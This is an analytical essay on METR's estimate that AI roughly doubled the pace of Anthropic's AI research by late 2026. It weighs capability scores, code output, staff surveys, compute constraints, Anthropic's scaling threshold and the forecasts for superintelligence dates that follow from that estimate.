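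Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It cut important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could speed up other AI developers. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter to a British parliamentary committee, the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused to hand over the full version. It accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify.

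METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities.

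### Capability scores since October 2025

The public part of METR's case relies on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
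| Analysis that includes all developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The scores have recently risen by about 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 means they previously rose by about 15 a year. At that earlier rate, the past year's gains would have taken almost two years.

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is more informative, because it shows how the result depends on assumptions about the tasks' relative difficulty. When a new model solves hard problems that its predecessor could not, the number of points it gains depends on how much harder the index rates those problems than the easier ones, and the test results alone don't determine that. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well,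 so there is little reason to discard those that give low results.

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the pooled comparison is misleading. Only the first explanation would be a good reason to prefer a lower figure for Anthropic.

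If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow during the baseline period before October 2025, a return to its normal pace would also look like an acceleration. A longer record might show whether that period was unusual, but Anthropic released its first competitive models only in 2023 and 2024.

Estimates of the speed-up have risen with newer models. Mowshowitz notes that the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, about six weeks before METR's assessment. A later card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7, and including the latest internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. Most of the METR team settled on about 2.

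These figures cover well-specified tasks, where a benchmark can score answers as right or wrong. The earlier evidence on research judgement gives no reason to assume that the pace of improvement on open-ended work has also doubled.

### How METR arrived at 80%

METR estimated that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. The figure is the team's guess after weighing the evidence. No published formula produces it, but some of the reasoning is public.

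METR first looked at training compute. Steady growth in compute produces steady gains in the index, so compute could explain a steeper slope only if it had grown faster than before. If Anthropic's compute and software efficiency had each been growing fourfold a year, effective compute would have grown 16-fold a year. Doubling the pace of progress would take 256-fold growth a year, so compute would have had to grow 64-fold a year if software efficiency kept improving at its old rate. Anthropic's spending on compute grew only about fourfold a year between 2023 and 2026. METR, which had the internal figures, was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

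That leaves better methods, which could have come from people or from AI. METR thought that other factors had contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI was mainly responsible for sustaining it. In the interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous forum writer, points out that Anthropic redacted one researcher's favoured explanation, which was something other than AI.

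If the pace of progress went from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8. At the ends of the range that METR would not find surprising, that figure would be about 1.2 or 2.6. AI would therefore be adding between about 0.2 and 1.6 times the old rate of progress, and error in the 80% estimate would widen that range.

So far, AI is helping people do research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described early signs that it soon might. Recursive self-improvement had probably begun in the loose sense of AI helping people improve AI, but it had not begun in the strict sense of an AI designing its own successor.

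### More code

Anthropic publishes several figures that relate more closely to researchers' daily work. By late 2025, AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code. This is weak evidence of faster research, because it doesn't measure how much useful work gets done. An engineer who spends as long checking Claude's code as they would have spent writing it saves no time, even if Claude writes all of it. The share also can't rise much once it passes 90%, however much better the models become.

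The amount of code has no such ceiling. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what this implies for labour uplift. If researchers used to spend half of their time coding, and coding and other work matter equally, then output is the square root of code multiplied by the square root of everything else:

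output = code^0.5 · other work^0.5

If researchers write eight times as much code and everything else stays the same, output is 2.8 times as high. Kwa found that this figure barely changes if code and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other. If they were strong complements, for instance, researchers would write eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would free nearly all of their coding time for other things.

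But a line of code may now be worth less. In METR's trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Claude uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, the eightfold increase in code amounts to about a 4.4-fold increase in work done, and the uplift is 2.1. If half of that code is also barely worth having, such as an extra chart that nobody would have made by hand, the uplift falls to 1.5. Much of the new code may also go into products for customers, which doesn't help research.

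Kwa thought an uplift of about 2.5 was a reasonable central estimate, but other METR staff disagreed. The timing of the increase in code per person is one reason to believe some of it is real. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the following quarter. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so a switch from human code to wordier AI code explains little of the later growth.

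### Staff estimates

Anthropic has also asked its employees how much AI helps them, and their answers have risen quickly:

| When | Who answered | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April survey | Heavy users of Claude | median 2, mean above 3 |
| April 2026 | Internal survey | geometric mean 4 |
| October 2026 | Informal polls on Slack, the company's chat service | average about 12 |

The earliest row comes from a forum post by wunan, who suspected that the answers were inflated. In the October poll, employees used emoji reactions to vote on how much faster the most capable internal model made them. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

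People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. People may also answer a different question from the one the researcher meant. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Someone who writes three reports in the time one used to take has tripled their speed, but the extra two may not have been worth writing before.

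A survey can also be badly made. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 used one to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found the survey to be weak evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on other evidence. This survey may have understated how useful AI was, whereas the later ones may have overstated it.

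In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt explained what the April figure would mean. Anthropic would have to consider itself just as well off with no AI assistance if every technical employee could do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. Greenblatt considered this very unlikely. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project took the survey into account and still put the speed-up at 2x, for coding alone.

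Randomised comparisons between models don't rely on self-reports. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The task was to make a fine-tuning script run faster, the kind of work that AI does best.

### Who leads the work, and who uses agents

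Anthropic also collects internal data on how much of its research Claude leads rather than assists with. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, which implies that people still led it in 2026. The share that Claude leads depends on how Anthropic divides the work into tasks. If Claude leads 60% of tasks but people keep the few that decide a project's direction, progress can still depend almost entirely on people.

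According to dprkay's reading of an OpenAI graph, an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile of AI use was using $7,500 worth of AI a day by mid-August 2026, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Over 250 working days, that would come to nearly $1.9 million at the prices customers pay. If running the models costs OpenAI a tenth of those prices, the real cost is about $190,000 a year, and three more doublings would raise it to about $1.5 million.

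The figure measures what goes into research, not what comes out. Ten agents trying the same problem in parallel cost ten times as much as one, but the extra nine may add little.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate. If AI has roughly doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more than a factor of two.

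Researchers improve software, but overall progress also comes from growing training compute. If software used to provide half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must contribute three times as much to double the overall pace. If software provided two-thirds, it must contribute 2.5 times as much. For a software share s, the required speed-up is 1 + 1/s. Cotra widens this to a range of 2 to 3 because both METR's estimate and AI's share in it are uncertain.

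Software progress in turn depends on labour and experiment compute. Cotra uses the simplest production function, in which the two matter equally and can replace each other moderately well. Labour then has an exponent of one half, so making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast requires speeding up labour by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.

Finally, faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute was enough to offset this. At 2.5 times the old speed, each year of software progress uses up two and a half years' worth of easy ideas, while the number of human researchers grows no faster than before. The uplift from AI must therefore keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly guesses that an uplift of 10 will be needed by October 2026, but the true figure could be much higher or lower.

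An uplift of 10 means that researchers do everything ten times as fast. This is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers, because ten people can't finish a chain of dependent steps in a tenth of the time.

The answer is sensitive to the weight of compute:

| Relative importance for software progress | Labour uplift if software is 2x as fast | 2.5x | 3x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour slightly more important (0.55 to 0.45) | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
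| Equal | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| Compute twice as important | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| Compute three times as important | 16 | 39 | 81 |

These figures would all be higher if they accounted for ideas getting harder to find. If compute is twice as important as labour, even the staff's estimate of 12 is too low for a software speed-up of 2.5. If the two are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of extra labour could more than double the rate of software progress. Anyone who believes compute is the main limit on research therefore has reason to doubt that AI labour doubled overall progress.

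Cotra finds it striking that the estimate of 10 is so close to the staff's 12. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because both numbers are very uncertain and the one from the polls is probably too high. Running the calculation forwards, from measures of uplift to overall pace, gives a better idea of what the weaker records support. This version assumes that software provides half of all progress, gives labour and compute equal importance, and ignores the loss of easy ideas:

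| Evidence | Labour uplift | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa's estimate from code, spring 2026 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Staff survey, April 2026 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Staff polls, October 2026 | 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

The records from the spring imply a speed-up of less than 2, even if staff estimated their uplift correctly. For AI labour alone to produce METR's figure by October, uplift would have had to grow severalfold in about half a year. Better models arrived in that time, so this isn't impossible. But if employees overestimate their uplift by a factor of two, the polls imply an overall pace of about 1.7, not 2.2.

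### Chips for experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the acceleration did not come from labour alone. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from the compute used for experiments. Once AI makes researchers several times as productive, the company has many more ideas to test and so has a strong reason to give research more chips.

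In Tadepalli's calculation, labour has an exponent of 0.55 and research compute 0.45, so if both rise by the same factor, software progress speeds up by that factor too. Speeding up software progress 2.5 times then requires labour to be only 2.5 times as fast, instead of the 5.3 times needed if compute stays fixed. The required uplift of 2.5 is close to Kwa's estimate. Splitting the credit in proportion to the exponents would give AI labour 44 percentage points of the 80% that METR assigns to AI, and extra research compute the other 36.

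This reading can't be entirely right unless Anthropic obtained many extra chips, because it requires 2.5 times as much research compute as the company's normal growth provided. If experiments already took about half of Anthropic's compute, as they would at OpenAI's ratio, moving every remaining chip to research would only have doubled research compute, and would have left none for customers or final training runs. Anthropic did rent more data centres in 2026, but compute was scarce and expensive. More likely, research compute rose somewhat faster than usual and contributed part of the speed-up.

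The size of that part matters a great deal for RSI under limited compute, because a company can shift chips from customers to experiments only until there are none left to shift. Gains from extra experiment compute would then stop, while gains from AI labour could continue on a fixed stock of hardware.

Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that progress roughly doubled without an acceleration in compute growth, and that this is strong evidence against the view that research needs labour and compute in nearly fixed proportions. Compute could still become the limit later, at an uplift of 30 or 100. Davidson thinks the doubling is more informative about how soon AI could automate research than about whether progress would keep accelerating afterwards. If Tadepalli is right that research compute did grow faster, the evidence against fixed proportions is weaker than Davidson thinks.

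Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. METR may simply have expected Anthropic to keep buying enough chips, in which case the finding has little bearing on what would happen without enough chips.

### A single jump, or reinforcement learning arriving late

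The steeper slope could reflect one exceptional model rather than a lasting speedup. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, was larger than Anthropic's Opus models and scored far above them. If progress jumped once and then continued at the old rate, a straight line fitted to the whole year would still be steeper. Mowshowitz accepts that a single jump could explain the public models' scores alone. It doesn't explain the scores of the unreleased models, which keep climbing faster than the old trend after the jump.

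dprkay redrew METR's graph, with the help of Claude, to allow for both possibilities. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted the scores quite well. When dprkay assumed that a new model takes ten weeks to affect research, the ratio was 1.69. On this reading, there was a real and lasting acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's main estimate. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. There are few models to go on, and some of them are probably versions of the same pretrained model, so the data can't distinguish well between these patterns.

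nostalgebraist suggests that the speed-up from large-scale RL reached Anthropic about a year after OpenAI, and this explanation is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's pace doubled in 2024, and nobody credits coding agents with that, because the agents of that time were not good enough. RL could have doubled Anthropic's pace too, without any help from AIs doing research.

METR partly answers this by distinguishing what started the acceleration from what sustains it. RL may have raised the pace in late 2025, but the easy early gains from RL run out as its share of compute grows, so something else must be sustaining the pace a year later. However, OpenAI's scores also kept rising at the faster rate long after its change, when agents still contributed little, so a sustained faster pace doesn't prove that AI is helping. METR says it had further reasons to credit AI, but Anthropic redacted them.

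The two explanations lead to different predictions. If RL gives each company a single doubling, Anthropic's pace should now level off and OpenAI's should stay where it is. If AI labour is the cause, OpenAI's capability scores should accelerate a second time, since its researchers use agents heavily. They had not clearly done so by early December 2026, although OpenAI's pretraining loss had begun to fall much faster. But the effects of this recent heavy use may only appear in models released in 2027.

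### Benchmarks, investors and missing evidence

Companies train on tasks that resemble benchmarks, and benchmark makers design new tests around tasks that are difficult for current models. Scores can therefore rise faster just because a company pays more attention to the tests. Such a rise would need further explanation only if the models had become more useful by the same amount, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so the best models' scores depend on fewer and fewer tasks. METR's time horizons for public models have been growing faster as well, but they also come from well-specified tasks.

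METR relied on benchmark scores and also saw internal measures such as pretraining metrics, which are much harder to improve by tuning a model for a test. This is the best answer to the charge that the scores reflect such tuning, but readers have to trust METR that the internal measures agreed with the scores.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public gives it a motive to look fast, because investors may pay more for a company whose research is speeding itself up. Anthropic also decided which data requests to grant. However, METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and Anthropic's earlier public statements were on the cautious side. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR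 calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. A company trying to impress investors would hardly have chosen the more modest wording for its public report, although the filing for the share sale came later and follows different rules.

The redactions alone don't favour either side. They may hide trade secrets that would help competitors, or evidence with several plausible interpretations. METR said that much of the redacted material was ambiguous and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. The ordinary ECI provides public evidence that the AECI rose faster. There is much less public evidence that AI caused 80% of the increase, and no published measurement contradicts an estimate of 50%.

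### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress as one of its warning signs. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing severe risks from its models, defines this as "dramatically accelerated progress". The definition requires that the company observe or expect overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automated research caused the speedup, rather than more compute or other inputs.

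In its share-sale filing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the company's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold, while agreeing that catastrophic risk from them was low. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review and did not see the unredacted version, concluded from the published findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold mentioned in the filing.

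On the published evidence, the second condition is easier to satisfy than the first, because it requires only a plausible cause, and AI is at least that. For the first condition, the measured ratio of 1.9 is slightly below 2, and METR's baseline, the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, may be slower than the policy's baseline, the fastest sustained pace. But the policy also counts an acceleration that Anthropic only expects. If the ratio was near 1.9 in October and still rising, Anthropic would have to explain why it did not expect to reach 2.

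## Forecasting models: from measured trends to dates

To get from a doubled pace at one company to a date for superintelligence, forecasters have to estimate how much better AI must still become and how much each improvement will speed up the next. The most detailed attempt is the AI Futures Model, whose makers have moved their dates both earlier and later by years since April 2025. In November 2026 they concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. They relied mainly on METR's estimate for Anthropic, and a modest error in that estimate could move the date by years.

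### How the AI Futures Model works

The model repeats one cycle. Effective compute determines the share of a company's coding that AI can do and the quality of AI's research taste. Coding ability and the supply of chips determine how many experiments the company completes, and taste determines how much it learns from each. The results raise software efficiency, though the same effort achieves less as ideas get harder to find. Higher efficiency and new chips then raise effective compute. The AI Futures Project runs the model many times with randomly drawn parameters to produce a range of possible dates.

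To predict when an Automated Coder (AC) will arrive, the forecasters also need an anchor, a measurement they can use to estimate how much effective compute an AC requires. In December 2025 they used METR's time horizon and extended its trend to the length they guessed an AC would need. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wondered whether an AC would need a horizon of one month or 100 years at an 80% success rate. If the horizon doubles every four months, the trend would reach 100 years more than three years after it reaches one month.

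The shape of the curve matters even more. An AI that beat people at coding tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, but the horizon never becomes infinite if every doubling takes equally long. The forecasters therefore preferred a curve in which each doubling takes less time than the last. With Kokotajlo's other parameters unchanged, a plain exponential delayed AC by five years, to 2034.

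These weaknesses led the team to add two more anchors in August 2026. One is the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips the company reserves for customers. The other anchor, which the team likes best, is coding uplift, the number of times faster AI makes software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes a simple version of this method, in which uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

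T = d · log₂[(u_AC − 1) / (u_now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for the present uplift (u_now), 20 for the uplift at which AC arrives (u_AC) and five months for the doubling time (d). Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. The time until AC (T) is therefore 21 months, which gives an arrival date of May 2028.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | AC arrives |
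|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| AC requires an uplift of 32 instead of 20 | late summer 2028 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months instead of 5 | November 2027 |
| Present uplift is 1.04 instead of 2 | spring 2030 |

The threshold for AC hardly matters, which is the main advantage over time horizons, but the method needs good data on present uplift, which are scarce. The value of 1.04 was Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, based on METR's second trial with developers. The 3.5-month doubling time comes from Anthropic's staff surveys, after a correction for Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually far ahead of the trend. The September 2025 figure was the median answer of 30 heavy users, while the April 2026 figure was the geometric mean of an internal survey, so part of the rise may come from the change in survey method.

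All three anchors gave similar dates for AC, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the parameters for all three. Eli Lifland, another forecaster, had also seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his own uplift parameters.

### Research taste and the limit on experiments

Once AI does all the coding, more coding labour adds little, because experiments still have to wait for chips. In the model, most further acceleration has to come from better research taste.

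In the extreme case, which the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity, improvements in taste, with no extra chips or coding, make each doubling of AI's contribution to research quicker than the last. Whether this happens depends on how much more valuable the best researcher's experiments are than a median researcher's, how fast AI's taste improves with effective compute, and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

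In the median case of the December 2025 model, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before, so taste alone would not produce an explosion. This corresponds to returns to research (r) of about 0.8, close to the estimate from computer chess. In the model behind the team's earlier forecast, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take about 26 months in the newer model and just over three months in the older one. The uncertainty is large, though, and doublings got faster in 38% of the newer model's simulations.

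To represent limited compute, the model also slows the growth of the company's chip stock in future years, restricts automated staff to a fixed share of those chips and, since August, includes the time it takes to train each new model. It leaves out AI that speeds up chip design, chip production or the wider economy, so the forecasters adjust for these effects by judgement. In December Lifland raised the chance of superintelligence within three years of AC from the model's 43% to 60%, mainly because of such effects and because a company with plenty of AI labour could choose research that needs fewer chips.

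### Twenty months of revisions

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a detailed scenario in which a company automates coding in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. They chose 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year, but their median dates were later because AI might also take much longer. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, and the scenario is faster than about 80% of possible futures.

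| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | AC | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

The milestones differ in difficulty. A superhuman coder must match a company with 30 copies of each programmer, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. AC is easier, so the forecasts slipped in December by more than the table shows. SAR is harder than AC, so the table also understates the November change.

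The December delay came mostly from corrections to the model. With median parameters, the date for a superhuman coder moved about five years, from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributed about two of those years to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The old model had implicitly assumed that software progress would not get harder, so AI that doubled the research effort would double the rate of progress forever. It also contained a bug that exaggerated how much early AI systems helped. Slower growth in compute and staff, new estimates of other parameters, and the inclusion of experiment compute each added about a year.

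In April 2026 the forecasts moved earlier because of new measurements. METR had updated its time horizon suite, and new models stayed on the faster trend that began in 2024. The AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower the 80% time horizon he required for AC from three years to one. That change brings AC forward by about six months if the horizon doubles every four months.

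The August revision was small, despite the new anchors. The forecasters' ranges remained wide and very different. Kokotajlo gave AC an 80% chance of arriving between January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Brendan Halstead, publishing a forecast for the first time, had a median of January 2029.

### The November forecasts

METR's assessment of Anthropic caused the largest revision. Lifland and colleagues calculated that it implied an AI-attributable pace of 1.7. They then estimated when SAR would arrive in several ways:

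| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that Anthropic's staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, if software alone can sustain acceleration | sometime in 2027 |
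| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match a pace of 1.7 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters concluded that SAR was likely to arrive in 2027, and they gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts describe what is technically possible, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. A pause by companies or strict regulation would therefore delay both without proving the forecasters wrong.

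The earliest date, February 2027, is the least convincing. To get it, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI's contribution had reached 1.7 by November 2026. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the team's, fewer than 4% of runs in August had reached that level. The remaining runs are therefore extreme, with strong feedback from automation. If part of Anthropic's speed-up came from something the model doesn't include, such as a late boost from reinforcement learning, the filter would select runs in which AI accounts for too much of the speed-up and future progress accelerates too much.

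In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with AI models' results in Epoch AI's and Anthropic's tests of research judgement. However, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, but only on tasks with checkable answers.

Lifland and colleagues also tried requiring a pace of 1.2 in May 2026. This made the forecast later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months was slower than in most of the runs that passed the first filter.

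Most of the straight-line and exponential extensions ignore further acceleration from automation, which would bring SAR sooner than they predict. But the staff reports behind the mid-2028 date are probably too high, which would mean SAR arrives later than that. Nearly every method also starts from evidence about one company, much of it from the same METR assessment. If that assessment overstated AI's role, most of the dates would be wrong in the same direction.

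### Superintelligence within a year?

Davidson's toy model puts superintelligence itself about a year away, but only if software can keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips, and Davidson is unsure that it can. In the model's feedback loop, a higher capability score provides more research labour, which provides more research effort, which raises the score again.

METR's findings changed his view of the first step most. Anthropic's models gained about two years' worth of progress on the capability index in a year, and this increased useful research labour much more than he had expected from a gain of that size. His view of the second step changed only slightly, because compute could still cap progress at several times today's pace. His view of the third changed a little. He thinks the evidence for an explosion "could still go either way".

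Cotra reaches a similar date with a shorter argument. If AI now lets researchers do a year's work in about a month, better AI should soon let them do it even faster, which would produce better AI sooner still. If this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The argument's weak point is its assumption that gains in labour will keep producing proportionate gains in progress.

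The uplift reported by staff tripled between April and October 2026, from 4 to 12. If it kept tripling every six months, it would reach 108 by October 2027. If software provides half of all progress, and labour and compute are equally important to software research, this ninefold increase would raise the overall pace only from 2.2 to 5.7 times the rate without uplift. The year would bring about three and a half years of progress at that rate, or less if ideas get harder to find. This might be enough for superintelligence if today's models are close to it, but it falls far short of an unlimited explosion.

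### An illustration: one measurement, very different dates

A simple equation shows why forecasts are so sensitive to recent measurements. Let v be the AI-attributable pace, so that v = 1 means AI adds nothing, and let it grow as

dv/dt = a·v²

One factor of v is there because faster progress produces better AI sooner. The other is there because each year's worth of progress, measured at the old rate, multiplies the pace by the same amount. The constant a sets the strength of this feedback. The solution is

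1/v(t) = 1/v₀ − a·t

where v₀ is the pace at the start. 1/v falls in a straight line, and when it reaches zero, v becomes infinite and the equation breaks down.

Suppose the pace, v, was 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. Then 1/v fell from 0.833 to 0.588 in half a year, or 0.49 a year. At that rate it would reach zero, where the equation breaks down, in another 1.2 years, around January 2028. If the November pace was only 1.3, 1/v fell by 0.128 a year and would reach zero in another 6 years, near the end of 2032.

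| Pace in November 2026, if it was 1.2 in May | Increase in pace per year's worth of progress | Equation breaks down after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 14% | 6 years |
| 1.5 | 40% | 2 years |
| 1.7 | 63% | 1.2 years |
| 2.0 | 95% | 9 months |

METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3, a wider range than the table's. If the pace was already 1.4 in May, a November pace of 1.7 would put the breakdown 2.3 years away instead of 1.2.

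Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues for a low November figure. If AI made every Anthropic researcher 7 times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. Tadepalli doubts its staff would accept that. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to a labour uplift of about 1.3 and an AI-attributable pace of 1.10 to 1.12, though he expects the true pace to be higher. The answers exclude the help GPT-5.2 already provided, so they probably understate the total. Still, if the November pace was no higher than May's 1.2, there would be no acceleration to extrapolate.

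The equation also assumes that progress accelerates smoothly. Epoch AI compared a hyperbola, an explosive curve of this type, with straight lines on several measures of AI capability. On the three measures that had sped up, two separate straight lines predicted the data best. Progress apparently jumped to a faster but steady rate when reasoning models arrived. Feedback from AI research may have become strong only since then, but two estimates of the pace six months apart are not enough to distinguish a one-time jump from the start of an explosion.

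A limit on compute would change the outcome in a different way. Suppose the pace follows the equation until it reaches a ceiling and then stays there. Nobody knows how much progress separates today's models from superintelligence, so take ten years' worth at the old rate as an example:

| Ceiling on the pace | Time for ten years' progress, if the pace was 1.7 in November | If it was 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
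| None | 1.2 years | 4.3 years |
| 10 | 1.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 4.3 years |
| 3 | 3.5 years | 4.6 years |

With a ceiling, progress settles at a faster steady rate instead of becoming infinite at some date. A ceiling of 5 doubles the wait if acceleration is strong. It makes no difference if acceleration is weak, because the company then makes ten years' progress before reaching the ceiling. Compute limits therefore matter most to people who expect superintelligence very soon. Even a ceiling of 3 would delay ten years' progress only until about the spring of 2030.

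### How accurate the forecasts have been

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what happened. They found that progress was on average about 65% as fast as predicted, and later raised this to about 75% with more data. The initial estimate depends on the averaging method, since averaging individual predictions instead of categories gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

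Individual results varied widely. In the scenario, scores on the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model actually reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the team's published graph, which contained an error.

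Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that the 65% figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The figure was only 17% for how much AI speeds up research, the quantity that matters most to recursive self-improvement. The team replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the forecast, which suggests that customers find the models useful. But revenue doesn't measure how much AI helps researchers, and the team attributed the 17% figure mainly to having overestimated how much AI was helping at the start.

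The scenario takes a year to go from automated coding to superintelligence. If events kept running at 65% of the scenario's speed, that transition would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in compute and staff. In August the team put the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. At 75%, automated coding would arrive in mid-2027.

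The forecasters' next error was in the opposite direction. Three months after the August update, METR's assessment implied a speed-up that had less than a 4% chance under the most aggressive version of the model. Either the model's forecast was too slow or METR's estimate is too high. If the true speed-up is near the low end of METR's range, it is much closer to the model's forecast. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

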